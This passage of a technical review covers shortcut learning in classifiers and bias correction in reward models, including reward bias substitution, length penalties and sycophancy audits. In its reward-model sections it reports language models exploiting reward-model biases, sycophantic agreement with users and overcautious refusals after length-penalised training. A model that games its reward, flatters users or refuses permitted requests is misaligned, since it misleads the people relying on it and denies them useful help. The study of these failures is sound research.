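Zheng and Makar observe in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* that existing work assumes people either know the possible shortcuts in advance or can discover them with interpretability tools. Each method above needs an edit, a set of pairs, a label or a description for every shortcut. GRIT's results with only one type of pair show what can happen to a cue that has no pairs of its own.

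The published baseline for GRIT isn't an ideal comparison because its learning rate was a hundredth of GRIT's. Bai and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier with GRIT's settings. When validation was weighted like the training data, background pairs alone reduced the average effect of the background from that classifier's 40 points to 14, but the object's effect rose from 28 to 32. Object pairs alone reduced the object's effect from 28 points to 6, while the background's rose from 40 to 46. On the log-odds scale, both unlisted effects fell slightly. The evidence for amplification is therefore weak, but the unlisted cue kept most of its influence each time.

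Kim and colleagues tested the same problem with more cues. They trained their model with labels for gender and age, then also separated the test images by whether the person's mouth was slightly open, and finally by whether the person was smiling. When every cue was uncommon, accuracy was 82.6% with two cues, 70.0% with three and 43.1% with four. They present the three-cue result as evidence that the method scales to more than two biases. The method did beat gDRO, which scored 61.4% with three cues and 29.6% with four, but its four-cue accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so the cues without training labels still misled the model badly.

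Smiling is a debatable shortcut, however, because it lifts the cheeks and so may have affected how annotators judged cheekbones. Some of the errors with four cues may come from ambiguous faces. Listing shortcuts therefore requires deciding what the task is, as well as finding cues that predict the label.

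## What has been achieved when the shortcuts are unknown?

Training data alone can't show which of two predictive cues is the core feature. Suppose cues A and B each match the label in 95% of the training images. A could be the core feature and B a shortcut, with annotators having mislabeled 5% of the images, or the roles of A and B could be swapped. The training data would be the same in both cases, so a method that receives nothing else would produce the same classifier.

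On images where A and B indicate different classes, each of that classifier's answers is right in one world and wrong in the other, because there are only two classes. The two accuracies therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or lower. More training data wouldn't help, because it would also be the same in both worlds.

The same thing could happen with real pictures. Someone who labelled the Waterbirds images by habitat and mislabelled 5% of them could produce exactly the labels the dataset has now.

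Li and colleagues described removing shortcuts without assumptions as impossible, citing *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022). That paper is about invariant learning, which divides the training data into environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. Lin and colleagues show that when nobody supplies the environments, inferring them from the data cannot identify the invariant features without further assumptions or additional information.

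With the swapped cues, an algorithm could split the training images so that A matches the label equally often in both parts while B does not, or the reverse. Each split makes a different cue look stable, and the data give no reason to prefer either split. Lin and colleagues therefore use auxiliary information to learn the environments, and derive necessary and sufficient conditions for their approach to work.

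In one passage, Li and colleagues leave out the qualification and call inferring shortcut labels theoretically impossible. That is too strong, since a method can succeed if its assumptions fit the dataset. Several assumptions could break the tie:

- The core feature always predicts the label, while shortcuts have exceptions. This is true of UrbanCars, where the label is the type of car, but not of a dataset with many annotation errors. It also gives no help against a shortcut that has no exceptions in the training data.
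- Networks learn shortcuts before core features. JTT and similar methods depend on this.
- Shortcuts account for more of the variation in a network's internal representation than core features do.
- Shortcuts make a network overconfident, or draw its attention to a small part of the input.

### Generic methods can help or do serious harm

Some widely used training techniques change the images or the loss without targeting any particular cue. Li and colleagues tested five of them on UrbanCars. Mixup blends two images and their labels, while Cutout erases part of an image. CutMix replaces a rectangle in one image with a piece of another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. AugMix combines several distorted versions of an image. Spectral decoupling, described earlier as a remedy for gradient starvation, penalises large output scores.

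The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published scores. The final column gives equal weight to the four combinations of common and uncommon cues.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Average effect of background | Average effect of object | Average accuracy over four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 | 37 | 33 | 74 |
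| Mixup | 98.3 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 61.8 | 33 | 30 | 78 |
| Cutout | 97.8 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 | 39 | 34 | 74 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 | 65 | 25 | 63 |
| AugMix | 98.2 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 | 35 | 37 | 75 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 | 24 | 13 | 84 |

CutMix tripled the background gap and left the network only 10.1% accurate when both cues were uncommon. The average effect of the background rose from 37 points to 65, or from about 3.0 to 4.9 in log-odds. That is a larger increase than any method with shortcut labels caused. The increase in the gap therefore doesn't come mainly from losing a helpful cue, unlike many of the increases in earlier experiments.

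A likely reason is the way CutMix assigns labels. The square around the car covers only a quarter of an UrbanCars image, so a pasted rectangle often contains mostly background. CutMix still gives that rectangle its share of the label, which trains the network to predict the class from the background.

CutMix instead reduced reliance on the watermark shortcut in ImageNet. Training a whole ResNet-50 with CutMix gave a carton gap of 22 points, compared with 40 for standard training, and the watermark lowered overall accuracy by 14.8 points instead of 26.7. The same augmentation can therefore increase reliance on one cue and reduce reliance on another, and someone who didn't know the shortcuts couldn't predict which would happen.

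Spectral decoupling was the most successful of the five, but Zhao and colleagues found that it barely changed accuracy on IN-9-W, the ImageNet-based dataset with a watermark for each class.

### MiMu trains a second model on the first one's attention

Zhao and colleagues designed MiMu for several unknown shortcuts. It works with transformers, which divide an input into words or image patches and use attention weights to decide how much each one contributes. MiMu gets class labels but no labels or descriptions of the shortcuts. It trains two models with the same architecture:

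1. Train a source model with cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the true label. The aim is to make its confidence match its accuracy.
2. Freeze the source model, and record its predictions and how much attention its last layer gives to each position.
3. Train a target model to predict the true labels and also to imitate the source model's predictions.
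4. While training the target model, hide some of its attention positions at random, so that it can't always concentrate on the same region.
5. At the remaining positions, bring the target model's attention closer to the source model's by reducing the largest differences between them.
6. Fit a logistic regression for each class to adjust the target model's final probabilities.

The training loss for the target model is

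*L* = *L*(labels) + λ₁ *L*(imitation) + λ₂ *L*(attention)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra terms matter.

It isn't obvious why the first step should favour the core feature. Cross-entropy and squared error are both lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities are correct given the cues the model uses. If a watermark always matches the class, a model can bring both losses to zero using the watermark alone. Any benefit from the squared error must therefore come from how it changes the course of training.

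Random masking has a clearer purpose, but it suits small cues best. Hiding a tenth of the patches will sometimes remove a watermark but will nearly always leave some of the background visible. Aligning the two models' attention could also pass on a shortcut the source model has learned.

The table shows percentage accuracy on IN-9-W and its three altered test sets. It includes two partial versions of MiMu, one with only the source model and one without the calibration in step 1.

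| Model | Ordinary images | Rand-B | Rand-W | Rand-B+W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.0 | 77.1 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| JTT | 98.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Source model alone | 97.5 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 77.9 |
| MiMu without calibration | 97.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
| Full MiMu | 97.8 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 78.7 |

MiMu beat standard training by 3.1, 6.8 and 4.5 points on the three altered sets, but the source model alone achieved most of this gain. On Rand-W, the source model did slightly better than full MiMu. The second model added 0.7 points on each of the other two sets, about one standard error for a single score.

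The other methods hardly differed in accuracy from standard training. LfF and spectral decoupling even matched it to four digits on Rand-B and Rand-W, which suggests that they barely changed the network. For these image baselines, Zhao and colleagues followed the settings from the Whac-A-Mole study, whose ImageNet comparison trained only the last layer. If the baselines had the same restriction here, MiMu had an advantage, because changing a model's attention requires training earlier layers too.

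It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing two shortcuts. As explained earlier, the backgrounds in Rand-W are uncertain, so these sets may not separate the two cues. On the drawings and cartoons, adding a misleading web address lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points with standard training and 0.4 with MiMu. MiMu was about four points more accurate than standard training with or without the address, so this gain must have come mostly from something other than ignoring the address.

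A few of the printed differences for that second dataset are also wrong. MiMu's improvement with replaced backgrounds should be 1.87 points instead of 1.69, which is the figure for the source model alone. JTT's improvement of 0.64 points on the watermarked drawings is printed as a decrease. Neither mistake affects the conclusions.

### MiMu's text results cover one family of shortcuts

The text experiments are weaker evidence about multiple shortcuts because both test sets target word overlap. On HANS, MiMu raised BERT's accuracy from 61.5% to 70.7%, slightly above the 69.2% achieved by the best correction that used prior knowledge of word overlap.

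The other test used a model trained to recognise duplicate questions on the website Quora. The test set, PAWS, contains pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words, but only some of the pairs have the same meaning. For instance, "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris" share every word but aren't duplicates.

| Method | Accuracy on duplicates | Accuracy on non-duplicates | Average of the two |
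|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.2 | 23.2 | 54.2 |
| Reweighting for word overlap | 89.2 | 50.6 | 69.9 |
| MiMu | 69.8 | 54.6 | 62.2 |

MiMu more than doubled accuracy on non-duplicates but lowered accuracy on duplicates by 15.4 points, so part of the improvement came from answering "not a duplicate" more often. The average still rose by eight points, but reweighting for the known bias raised it by almost 16 and improved both classes. The two partial versions of MiMu each averaged about 51.6%, lower than standard training, even though either one achieved most of the gain on images.

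### Giving different biases to different experts

Another approach is to train several submodels, called experts, in the hope that they will learn different cues. *Partition-And-Debias* (Li, Vo and Nakayama, 2023) applies this approach to images when both the kinds of bias and their number are unknown. The method divides the biases among the experts during training, and a gating module combines the experts' outputs into one prediction.

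Honda and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, applied a mixture of experts to language tasks. They left the experts' shortcuts in place and changed only how the model combines predictions at test time. A mixture normally gives more weight to the experts that seem most suitable for an input. Because that weighting reflects the training data, it may be wrong once a shortcut stops working. Honda and colleagues therefore combined the predictions pessimistically.

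A simple pessimistic rule scores each answer by the lowest probability any expert assigns it, then chooses the answer with the highest score. Suppose an expert that relies on word overlap gives "entailment" a probability of 85%, while one that uses the sentences' meaning gives it 10%. "Entailment" then scores 10% and "non-entailment" 15%, so the rule correctly chooses "non-entailment". But if the first expert had been 95% confident, "non-entailment" would have scored only 5%, and the rule would have wrongly chosen "entailment". With two answers, this rule always follows the most confident expert, whether or not that expert uses the core feature.

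Both approaches also require the experts to learn different shortcuts, and something in the training has to make them do so. Networks with different architectures and initializations tend to rely on the same cue, and adding a second biased network to LfF did not help on UrbanCars.

### Similar images from different classes

In October 2026, Mertia and colleagues proposed a way to correct the features of a frozen pretrained network such as CLIP, using only class labels and the similarity between images. For example, an urban car and a country car photographed in front of similar forests have different labels, so whatever makes the images look alike is probably not the core feature.

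The method first finds pairs of training images from different classes whose features are unusually similar, and pairs from the same class whose features are unusually different. It then learns a linear map that pushes the first kind of pair apart and pulls the second kind together. Each pair stops affecting the map once its similarity passes a set limit. Finally, an ordinary linear classifier learns the task from the transformed features.

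This procedure works well on UrbanCars. Among all 16 million pairs of training images from different classes, 18.1% share a background type, an object type or both. Among the 986 most similar pairs, 94.8% share at least one and 47.6% share both. A single list of similar pairs can therefore expose both shortcuts, which was the main difficulty for JTT.

| Frozen CLIP features | Only background uncommon, worst accuracy | Only object uncommon, worst accuracy | Both uncommon, worst accuracy |
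|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68.6 | 65.3 | 38.7 |
| PRISM | 32.3 | 33.1 | 3.2 |
| PRISM, given the true shortcuts | 49.2 | 45.2 | 17.7 |
| Pair-based correction | 85.2 | 83.6 | 81.2 |

PRISM, an earlier method, prompts a language model to guess the shortcuts from the class names and then removes them from the features. The model might guess that country cars appear on country roads, but it is unlikely to guess that a cow is pasted to the right of each one. PRISM did much worse than no correction, even when Mertia and colleagues supplied accurate descriptions of the shortcuts. They suggest that the two shortcuts overlap in CLIP's features, so removing one leaves traces of the other and also damages useful information.

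The pair-based correction avoids that guesswork, but it assumes that the core feature always predicts the label. If the labels are correct, images from different classes can't show the same type of car, so any similarity between them must come from something else. The method also can't find a shortcut that has no exceptions. If every class in IN-9-W always has its own watermark, no two training images from different classes share a watermark, so the method has no such pairs to push apart.

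The pretrained network also matters. Switching from CLIP to DINOv3, a newer network trained only on images, helped almost as much without correction as correcting CLIP did. In single runs, the correction raised the lowest group accuracy when both cues were uncommon from 38.7% to 83.9% for CLIP, from 62.9% to 87.1% for SigLIP, and from 80.6% to 83.9% for DINOv3. The scores are consistent with 62 test images per group, so the DINOv3 improvement amounts to two images.

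### Reducing the advantage of large features

Whitening is an even simpler method that rescales a network's features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) applied it before training a linear classifier on the features. Their method uses no information about shortcuts, but relies on the assumption that the features that vary most are more likely to be spurious.

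The reason it can work is that a linear classifier normally has a penalty on large weights. If the features vary along direction *k* with variance λ*ₖ*, and *vₖ* is how much the classifier uses that direction after rescaling, then the penalty is proportional to

Σ *vₖ*² / λ*ₖ*

The penalty for using a direction with variance 25 is therefore a twenty-fifth of the penalty for using one with variance 1. Whitening removes this difference by setting every λ*ₖ* to 1.

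Holstege and colleagues also derive a formula for a simple model with one core feature, one shortcut and many noise features. In their simulation, the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time and is five times as large as the core feature. With those values, the formula implies that a classifier trained on whitened features will rely on the core feature about 46 times as much as on the shortcut. Whitening removes the advantage of size, so this ratio holds however large the shortcut is, and the classifier favours the core feature because it is more reliable. As the shortcut's agreement with the label approaches 100%, the formula implies that the two features approach equal influence.

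On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. It also helped on the celebrity faces but made no significant difference on MNLI, where the shortcut was negation words. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple feature by their definition, and that a model may need it to do the task.

They tested only datasets with one labelled shortcut. Whitening might work for two shortcuts, because it treats all directions alike and doesn't have to identify either cue. Changing the background of an UrbanCars image changes CLIP's features much more than changing the co-occurring object does, so whitening would probably weaken the background shortcut more. The success of spectral decoupling on UrbanCars is another reason to try whitening, since Holstege and colleagues show that the two methods are mathematically related.

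### A tree of easy and hard examples

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, also build on the idea that networks learn shortcuts first, but use early mistakes differently from JTT. Their method, neural classification trees, first trains a network to predict the classes. It then splits each class into an "easy" branch for the images the network got right and a "hard" branch for the rest. The network next learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and the process can repeat. For a new image, the model chooses the highest-scoring branch and reports its class.

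They calculate how well the first split should isolate the exceptions. Suppose a shortcut matches the label with probability ρ, and the first network follows the shortcut except on a small share ε of the images. The share of exceptions among its mistakes is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, exceptions make up only 5% of the training images but 72% of the mistakes. In experiments on Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82% of land birds on water and 74% of water birds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 63.3% for standard training.

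A tree might suit two shortcuts better than JTT's single list, because a later split can separate examples that an earlier split left together. With two classes and three rounds of training, the tree has eight branches, as many as UrbanCars has groups. However, only ten training images in each UrbanCars class have both cues uncommon, and the method can merge very small branches into larger ones. Later mistakes may also reflect difficulty in telling easy images from hard ones, rather than a second shortcut. None of the five datasets Garg and colleagues used is a two-shortcut test set, so it isn't known whether the tree would find both shortcuts.

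### Choosing settings can bring back the missing knowledge

All of these methods have settings, such as the number of rounds, the strength of a penalty or the share of attention to hide. Choosing these settings by worst-group validation accuracy requires shortcut labels.

Li and colleagues chose when to stop training the generic methods on UrbanCars in this way. Someone with only ordinary validation data would probably have preferred different methods. Mixup has the highest in-distribution accuracy of the five, while spectral decoupling is slightly worse than standard training on that measure. Yet spectral decoupling has the highest average accuracy over the four combinations of cues, by a clear margin.

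That second comparison needs only validation data in which all four combinations are equally common, not shortcut labels for each image. But someone must know the shortcuts to create such data. A classifier that uses only the background would score 95% on validation images with the training proportions and 50% on balanced ones. Overall accuracy on a balanced set therefore reveals reliance on a shortcut, even without measuring accuracy for each group.

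This may have affected the pair-based correction. Mertia and colleagues chose its similarity thresholds and limits on a validation split but don't state which metric they used. If they used UrbanCars' own validation set, which is balanced, even average accuracy would have favoured settings that removed both shortcuts. However, they report that accuracy stays within a few points of the best over a broad range of thresholds, so the choice matters less.

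For MiMu, Zhao and colleagues recommend hiding 20% of the positions in text and 10% in images. They justify these values by accuracy on the altered test sets, which someone who doesn't know the shortcut wouldn't have.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) shows the value of balanced data. The method retrains the end of an image network on a small balanced dataset and uses attention to select the useful parts of each image. The table gives average UrbanCars accuracy on images where the shortcut correlation doesn't hold, a different measure from accuracy when both cues are uncommon.

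| Method | Use of the small balanced dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Mixed into the training data | 73.0 |
| JTT | Mixed into the training data | 76.0 |
| DFR | Used to retrain the last layer | 87.1 |
| Deep Attention Reweighting | Used to retrain attention and the last layer | 89.7 |

All four methods had access to the same images, so the extra data alone can't explain the differences. JTT, which had to infer which examples were exceptions, gained three points, compared with 14 for DFR, which was given a small set known to be balanced.

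Two of the 2026 methods also avoid using shortcut labels in model selection. Garg and colleagues use the tree's own branches as stand-ins for the groups, and stop adding branches when accuracy on the worst branch falls too far. This works only if the branches match the real groups, and a shortcut the tree misses will not affect the choice. Holstege and colleagues choose the penalty using validation data that keeps the shortcut correlation, and balance only the classes.

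The next table compares what each method used.

| Method | Information used in training | Assumption about shortcuts | How the researchers chose settings | Tested with two planted shortcuts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral decoupling, as tested by Li and colleagues | Class labels | They make outputs too confident | Validation labels for both shortcuts | Yes |
| MiMu, from Zhao and colleagues | Class labels | They cause overconfidence and narrow attention | Masking share justified by altered test sets | Yes |
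| Pair-based correction, from Mertia and colleagues | Class labels and a pretrained network | They make images from different classes look similar | Validation data, measure not stated | Yes |
| Classification trees, from Garg and colleagues | Class labels | Networks learn them first | Accuracy on inferred groups | No |
| Whitening, from Holstege and colleagues | Class labels | They vary more than core features | Validation data balanced only by class | No |
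| Deep Attention Reweighting, from Chew and Wang | Class labels and a small balanced dataset | The dataset's designers know what to balance | Validation data | Yes |

The two methods with the strictest model selection have no results with two planted shortcuts. Of the methods tested with two, some had their settings chosen using information about the shortcuts, and the others may have. Applying the stricter selection to UrbanCars would be difficult with a small validation set. If 500 validation images had the same proportions as the training set, only one or two would have both cues uncommon, too few to show whether a setting had worked.

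## Does the same happen when one bias is removed from a reward model?

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. They usually start with pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which answer people preferred. The reward model learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

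A reward model can learn shortcuts from these comparisons. If people chose the longer answer more often than not, length predicts their choices even where it adds nothing. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found several biases in five reward models, four of them recent:

- Length: all five treated long and short versions of a correct answer differently, though not all in the same direction.
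- Confidence: expressing uncertainty in a correct answer ("I'm not entirely sure, but...") lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
- Agreement with the user (sycophancy): when the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time, on questions they otherwise got right.
- Style: scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

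Features such as length and confidence are harder to classify as shortcuts than the background of a bird photograph. An answer may be long because it explains more, or confident because it is right. Removing the effect of length from the score can therefore remove useful evidence of quality along with the shortcut.

### Training changes the answers

Unlike an image classifier, which has no influence over its test images, a reward model affects which answers it has to score, because the language model is trained to write answers that score well. A preference that rarely matters on ordinary answers can therefore matter a great deal once the language model learns to exploit it.

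RLHF usually limits this movement with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The strength of the penalty is *β*, and in theory the best trained model gives each answer the probability

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(score / *β*)

If one answer scores *β* points more than another, training makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when developers remove one bias from a reward model's score and train a language model on the result, the language model may exploit another bias instead. Similarly, correcting an image classifier for one shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

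### Subtracting one feature

Their analysis begins with audit data, a fixed collection of answers for testing the reward model. Let Φ be the list of measured features of an answer, such as its length and confidence, and let *R* be the reward model's score. The linear reliance of the score on the features is

*g* = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ*R*]

where E is the average over the audit data. These are the weights of the best linear fit of the score to the features. The weight for length measures how much the score changes with length when the other listed features stay the same.

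The standard correction subtracts one feature's contribution:

corrected score = *R* − *gᵢφᵢ*

Here *φᵢ* is the targeted feature and *gᵢ* is its weight. On the audit data, reliance on that feature falls to exactly zero, and reliance on every other listed feature stays the same. This correction will therefore always pass an audit of length bias, because it uses the same data and measure as the audit.

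### One audit, five outcomes

The correction can still fail, as this example adapted from the paper shows. Suppose the score is length + confidence + quality, but only quality has real value. The correction removes length and leaves confidence + quality.

Suppose also that *β* is 1 and that each feature of the starting model's answers is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training then raises each feature's average by the sum of its covariances with the rewarded features, which includes its own variance of 1 if it is rewarded.

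If longer answers contain more hedging, length and confidence might have a correlation of −0.5. Training on the original score then raises average confidence by only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the reward for length favours hedged answers. Training on the corrected score raises it by 1. If length also has a correlation of 0.3 with quality, the correction lowers the gain in quality from 1.3 to 1. The table shows this case and four others, assuming confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

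| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence, original → corrected score | Quality, original → corrected score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.7 → 1.0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.7 → 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |
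| 0 | 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | No effect on either |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and audit data, and only the starting language model differs. Lamparth and colleagues also count it as a neutral kind of substitution when another bias changes but quality does not.

Their impossibility theorem uses a construction like the first four rows. It shows that four starting models can have different outcomes even though every score computed from the audit data is the same for all four. This holds even if the audit includes the true quality of every answer. More audit examples or extra test categories wouldn't help, because they would contain no information about the starting model.

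The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also requires audit answers that come from somewhere other than the starting model. If the answers come from the starting model and *β* is known, a tester can weight each answer by exp(score / *β*) to estimate what the trained model will write. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the starting model rarely produces.

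The paper defines substitution more broadly than the name suggests, counting any change in another spurious feature, whether up or down. In the published proof, the two spurious features have a correlation of +0.5, so the correction lowers the average of the second one from 1.5 to 1 (with *β* = 1), which most people would call a second bias shrinking. Reversing the sign of the correlation, as in the table, gives a proof in which the second bias grows.

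In the example, the score gives confidence the same weight before and after the correction, so no effort shifts from length to confidence. Confidence rises because the reward for length had been holding it down, much as the image classifiers' gaps grew when they lost a helpful cue. Effort could shift if developers trained until the model had moved a fixed distance from its starting point, instead of keeping *β* fixed. With three uncorrelated features, removing length would then let the model move about 22% further on confidence, but also 22% further on quality.

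### What an adequate test would measure

A second theorem states that a tester can identify the outcome by comparing the answers of two language models, one trained on the original score and one on the corrected score, on true quality and on the average of every other spurious feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which use the same comparisons. In practice, nobody has a perfect measure of quality or a complete list of spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that such a test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures.

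They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using at least two starting models from different families. A short training run or best-of-N selection would be enough. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks one.

They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Halving every score doesn't change the rankings, so it doesn't show up in ranking accuracy, but it has the same effect on training as doubling *β*. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread, and that alone may change how the trained model behaves.

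### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues tested their argument on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters. They trained it on general requests for 600 steps, using a recent reward model from the Skywork family. At each step, the language model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The reward was

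reward = reward model's score − *λ* × (number of tokens / 100)

A token is a word or part of a word. The researchers trained four models with different random seeds at each of three values of *λ* (0, 4 and 8).

They then tested factual knowledge with MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA, which requires the model to supply the answer itself. For TriviaQA, the model also gave an estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. The table shows averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the measures that changed most.

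| Measure | Before training | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 4 | *λ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 [194–212] | 188 [181–195] | 170 [161–179] |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 [53–58] | 52 [47–57] | 41 [29–52] |
| Stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 [78–82] | 82 [80–83] | 84 [82–85] |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 [23–28] | 30 [26–34] | 41 [32–50] |
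| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects (%) | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 without the penalty to 0.65 with the strongest penalty. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned an answer when the user objected, did not change significantly.

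Training without the length penalty (*λ* = 0) left accuracy, confidence and calibration about where they started, so the penalty caused the damage.

But it is less clear that the model exchanged one bias for another. With the strongest penalty, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points and higher confidence for only four. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution because the small rise in confidence was statistically significant. Without that rise, the same loss of accuracy would count as overcorrection.

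Unpenalised training lengthened answers from 192 to 204 tokens, and a penalty of *λ* = 4 shortened them to 188. At that setting, the changes in accuracy and confidence were at or near the limit of what four seeds could detect. The clear damage came from the strongest penalty, *λ* = 8, which also made answers much shorter than the starting model's. The theory subtracts a reliance measured on data, whereas this experiment used fixed penalties that could overcorrect.

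The mechanism is plausible, since reward models penalise hedging and a shorter answer has less room for it. But Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the reward model scored the trained model's more confident answers higher. They also measured confidence on trivia questions rather than on the kind of requests used in training, while the theory defines every outcome on the same prompts.

All twelve runs used one small language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Some independent evidence comes from Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained larger models with a similar length penalty and a different reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalised model still got worse late in training, this time through overcautious refusals. However, Miao and colleagues only showed examples of these refusals and didn't compare how often they occurred with and without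 the penalty.

Whether the harm was visible depended on the measurements as much as on the model. A team that tracked only length, MMLU and sycophancy would have found shorter answers and no sign of harm. The loss showed up on TriviaQA, but a different penalty might damage something that neither MMLU nor TriviaQA covers.

Correlations in existing answers can suggest which other biases to track. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to online posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. Penalising length might therefore favour sycophancy, although the penalty had no clear effect on it in the training experiment. When the researchers instead used a separate yes-or-no verdict from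 each model, they found no reliable link with length.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models and related training methods. None reported enough evidence to certify success by the reviewers' standard. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only in the reviewers' own tests. Another 12 reported better results from the trained language model but didn't measure enough other biases to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on the trained model's quality.

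The result is less damning than it sounds, because the review applies a standard that its own authors introduced. The twelve works may well have improved their models, but they don't provide evidence that other biases stayed the same.

Even when a correction clearly fails, the cause can be unclear. In 2025, Bu and colleagues tested a correction that balances the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the reward model's training data. An AI judge preferred the resulting language model to the uncorrected one in 25% of comparisons and preferred the uncorrected one in 45%. The corrected model's answers were also shorter than the starting model's, at 125 tokens instead of 198. This could be overcorrection, with the new model leaving out useful detail, or harmful substitution, with another bias having grown. Bu and colleagues didn't measure other biases, so their results don't show which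 explanation is right.

### Removing length bias on average but not within a prompt

Lamparth and colleagues applied two published correction methods to the five reward models from the earlier bias study to test whether the corrections still work when the models are used to select answers. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

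The first method, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length across all the answers and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, while selection is only among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. In three of the five reward models, a preference for longer answers became one for shorter answers.

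The two figures can differ because prompts affect answer length. For example, a request for an essay gets longer answers than a request for a date. A curve fitted to answers pooled across prompts mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt, and subtracting it can remove too much of the latter.

The second method comes from Fein and colleagues. They record the reward model's internal activations for long and short correct answers, then calculate the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction *p*, scaled to length 1, that roughly represents wordiness. The method removes that direction from each answer's activations *h*:

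corrected *h* = *h* − (*pᵀh*)*p*

It brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero in all five reward models. The next table shows how often an AI judge preferred the answer the corrected reward model selected to the one the original selected, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Curve subtraction (%) | Direction removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 50.4 | 54.4 |
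| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 51.2 | 51.8 |

Direction removal did better on four reward models, but its result on the AllenAI model was the worst single result, even though it moved that model's length correlation closer to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011. Curve subtraction gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest preference for short answers in the test (a correlation of −0.228), yet the answers that model selected improved slightly. The remaining length correlation therefore didn't reliably predict answer quality.

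These tests show that a correction can work on pooled data but fail where selection happens. The researchers measured only length bias in the selected answers, so the tests are not evidence of substitution.

### When a length correction reverses the bias

A correction can also overshoot on the feature it targets. Fein and colleagues tested for this using school mathematics problems. They had a language model write three kinds of answer: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a correct but wordy one of about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is wordy.

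The older DeBERTa reward model chose wordy correct answers much more often than concise ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this reversed the bias.

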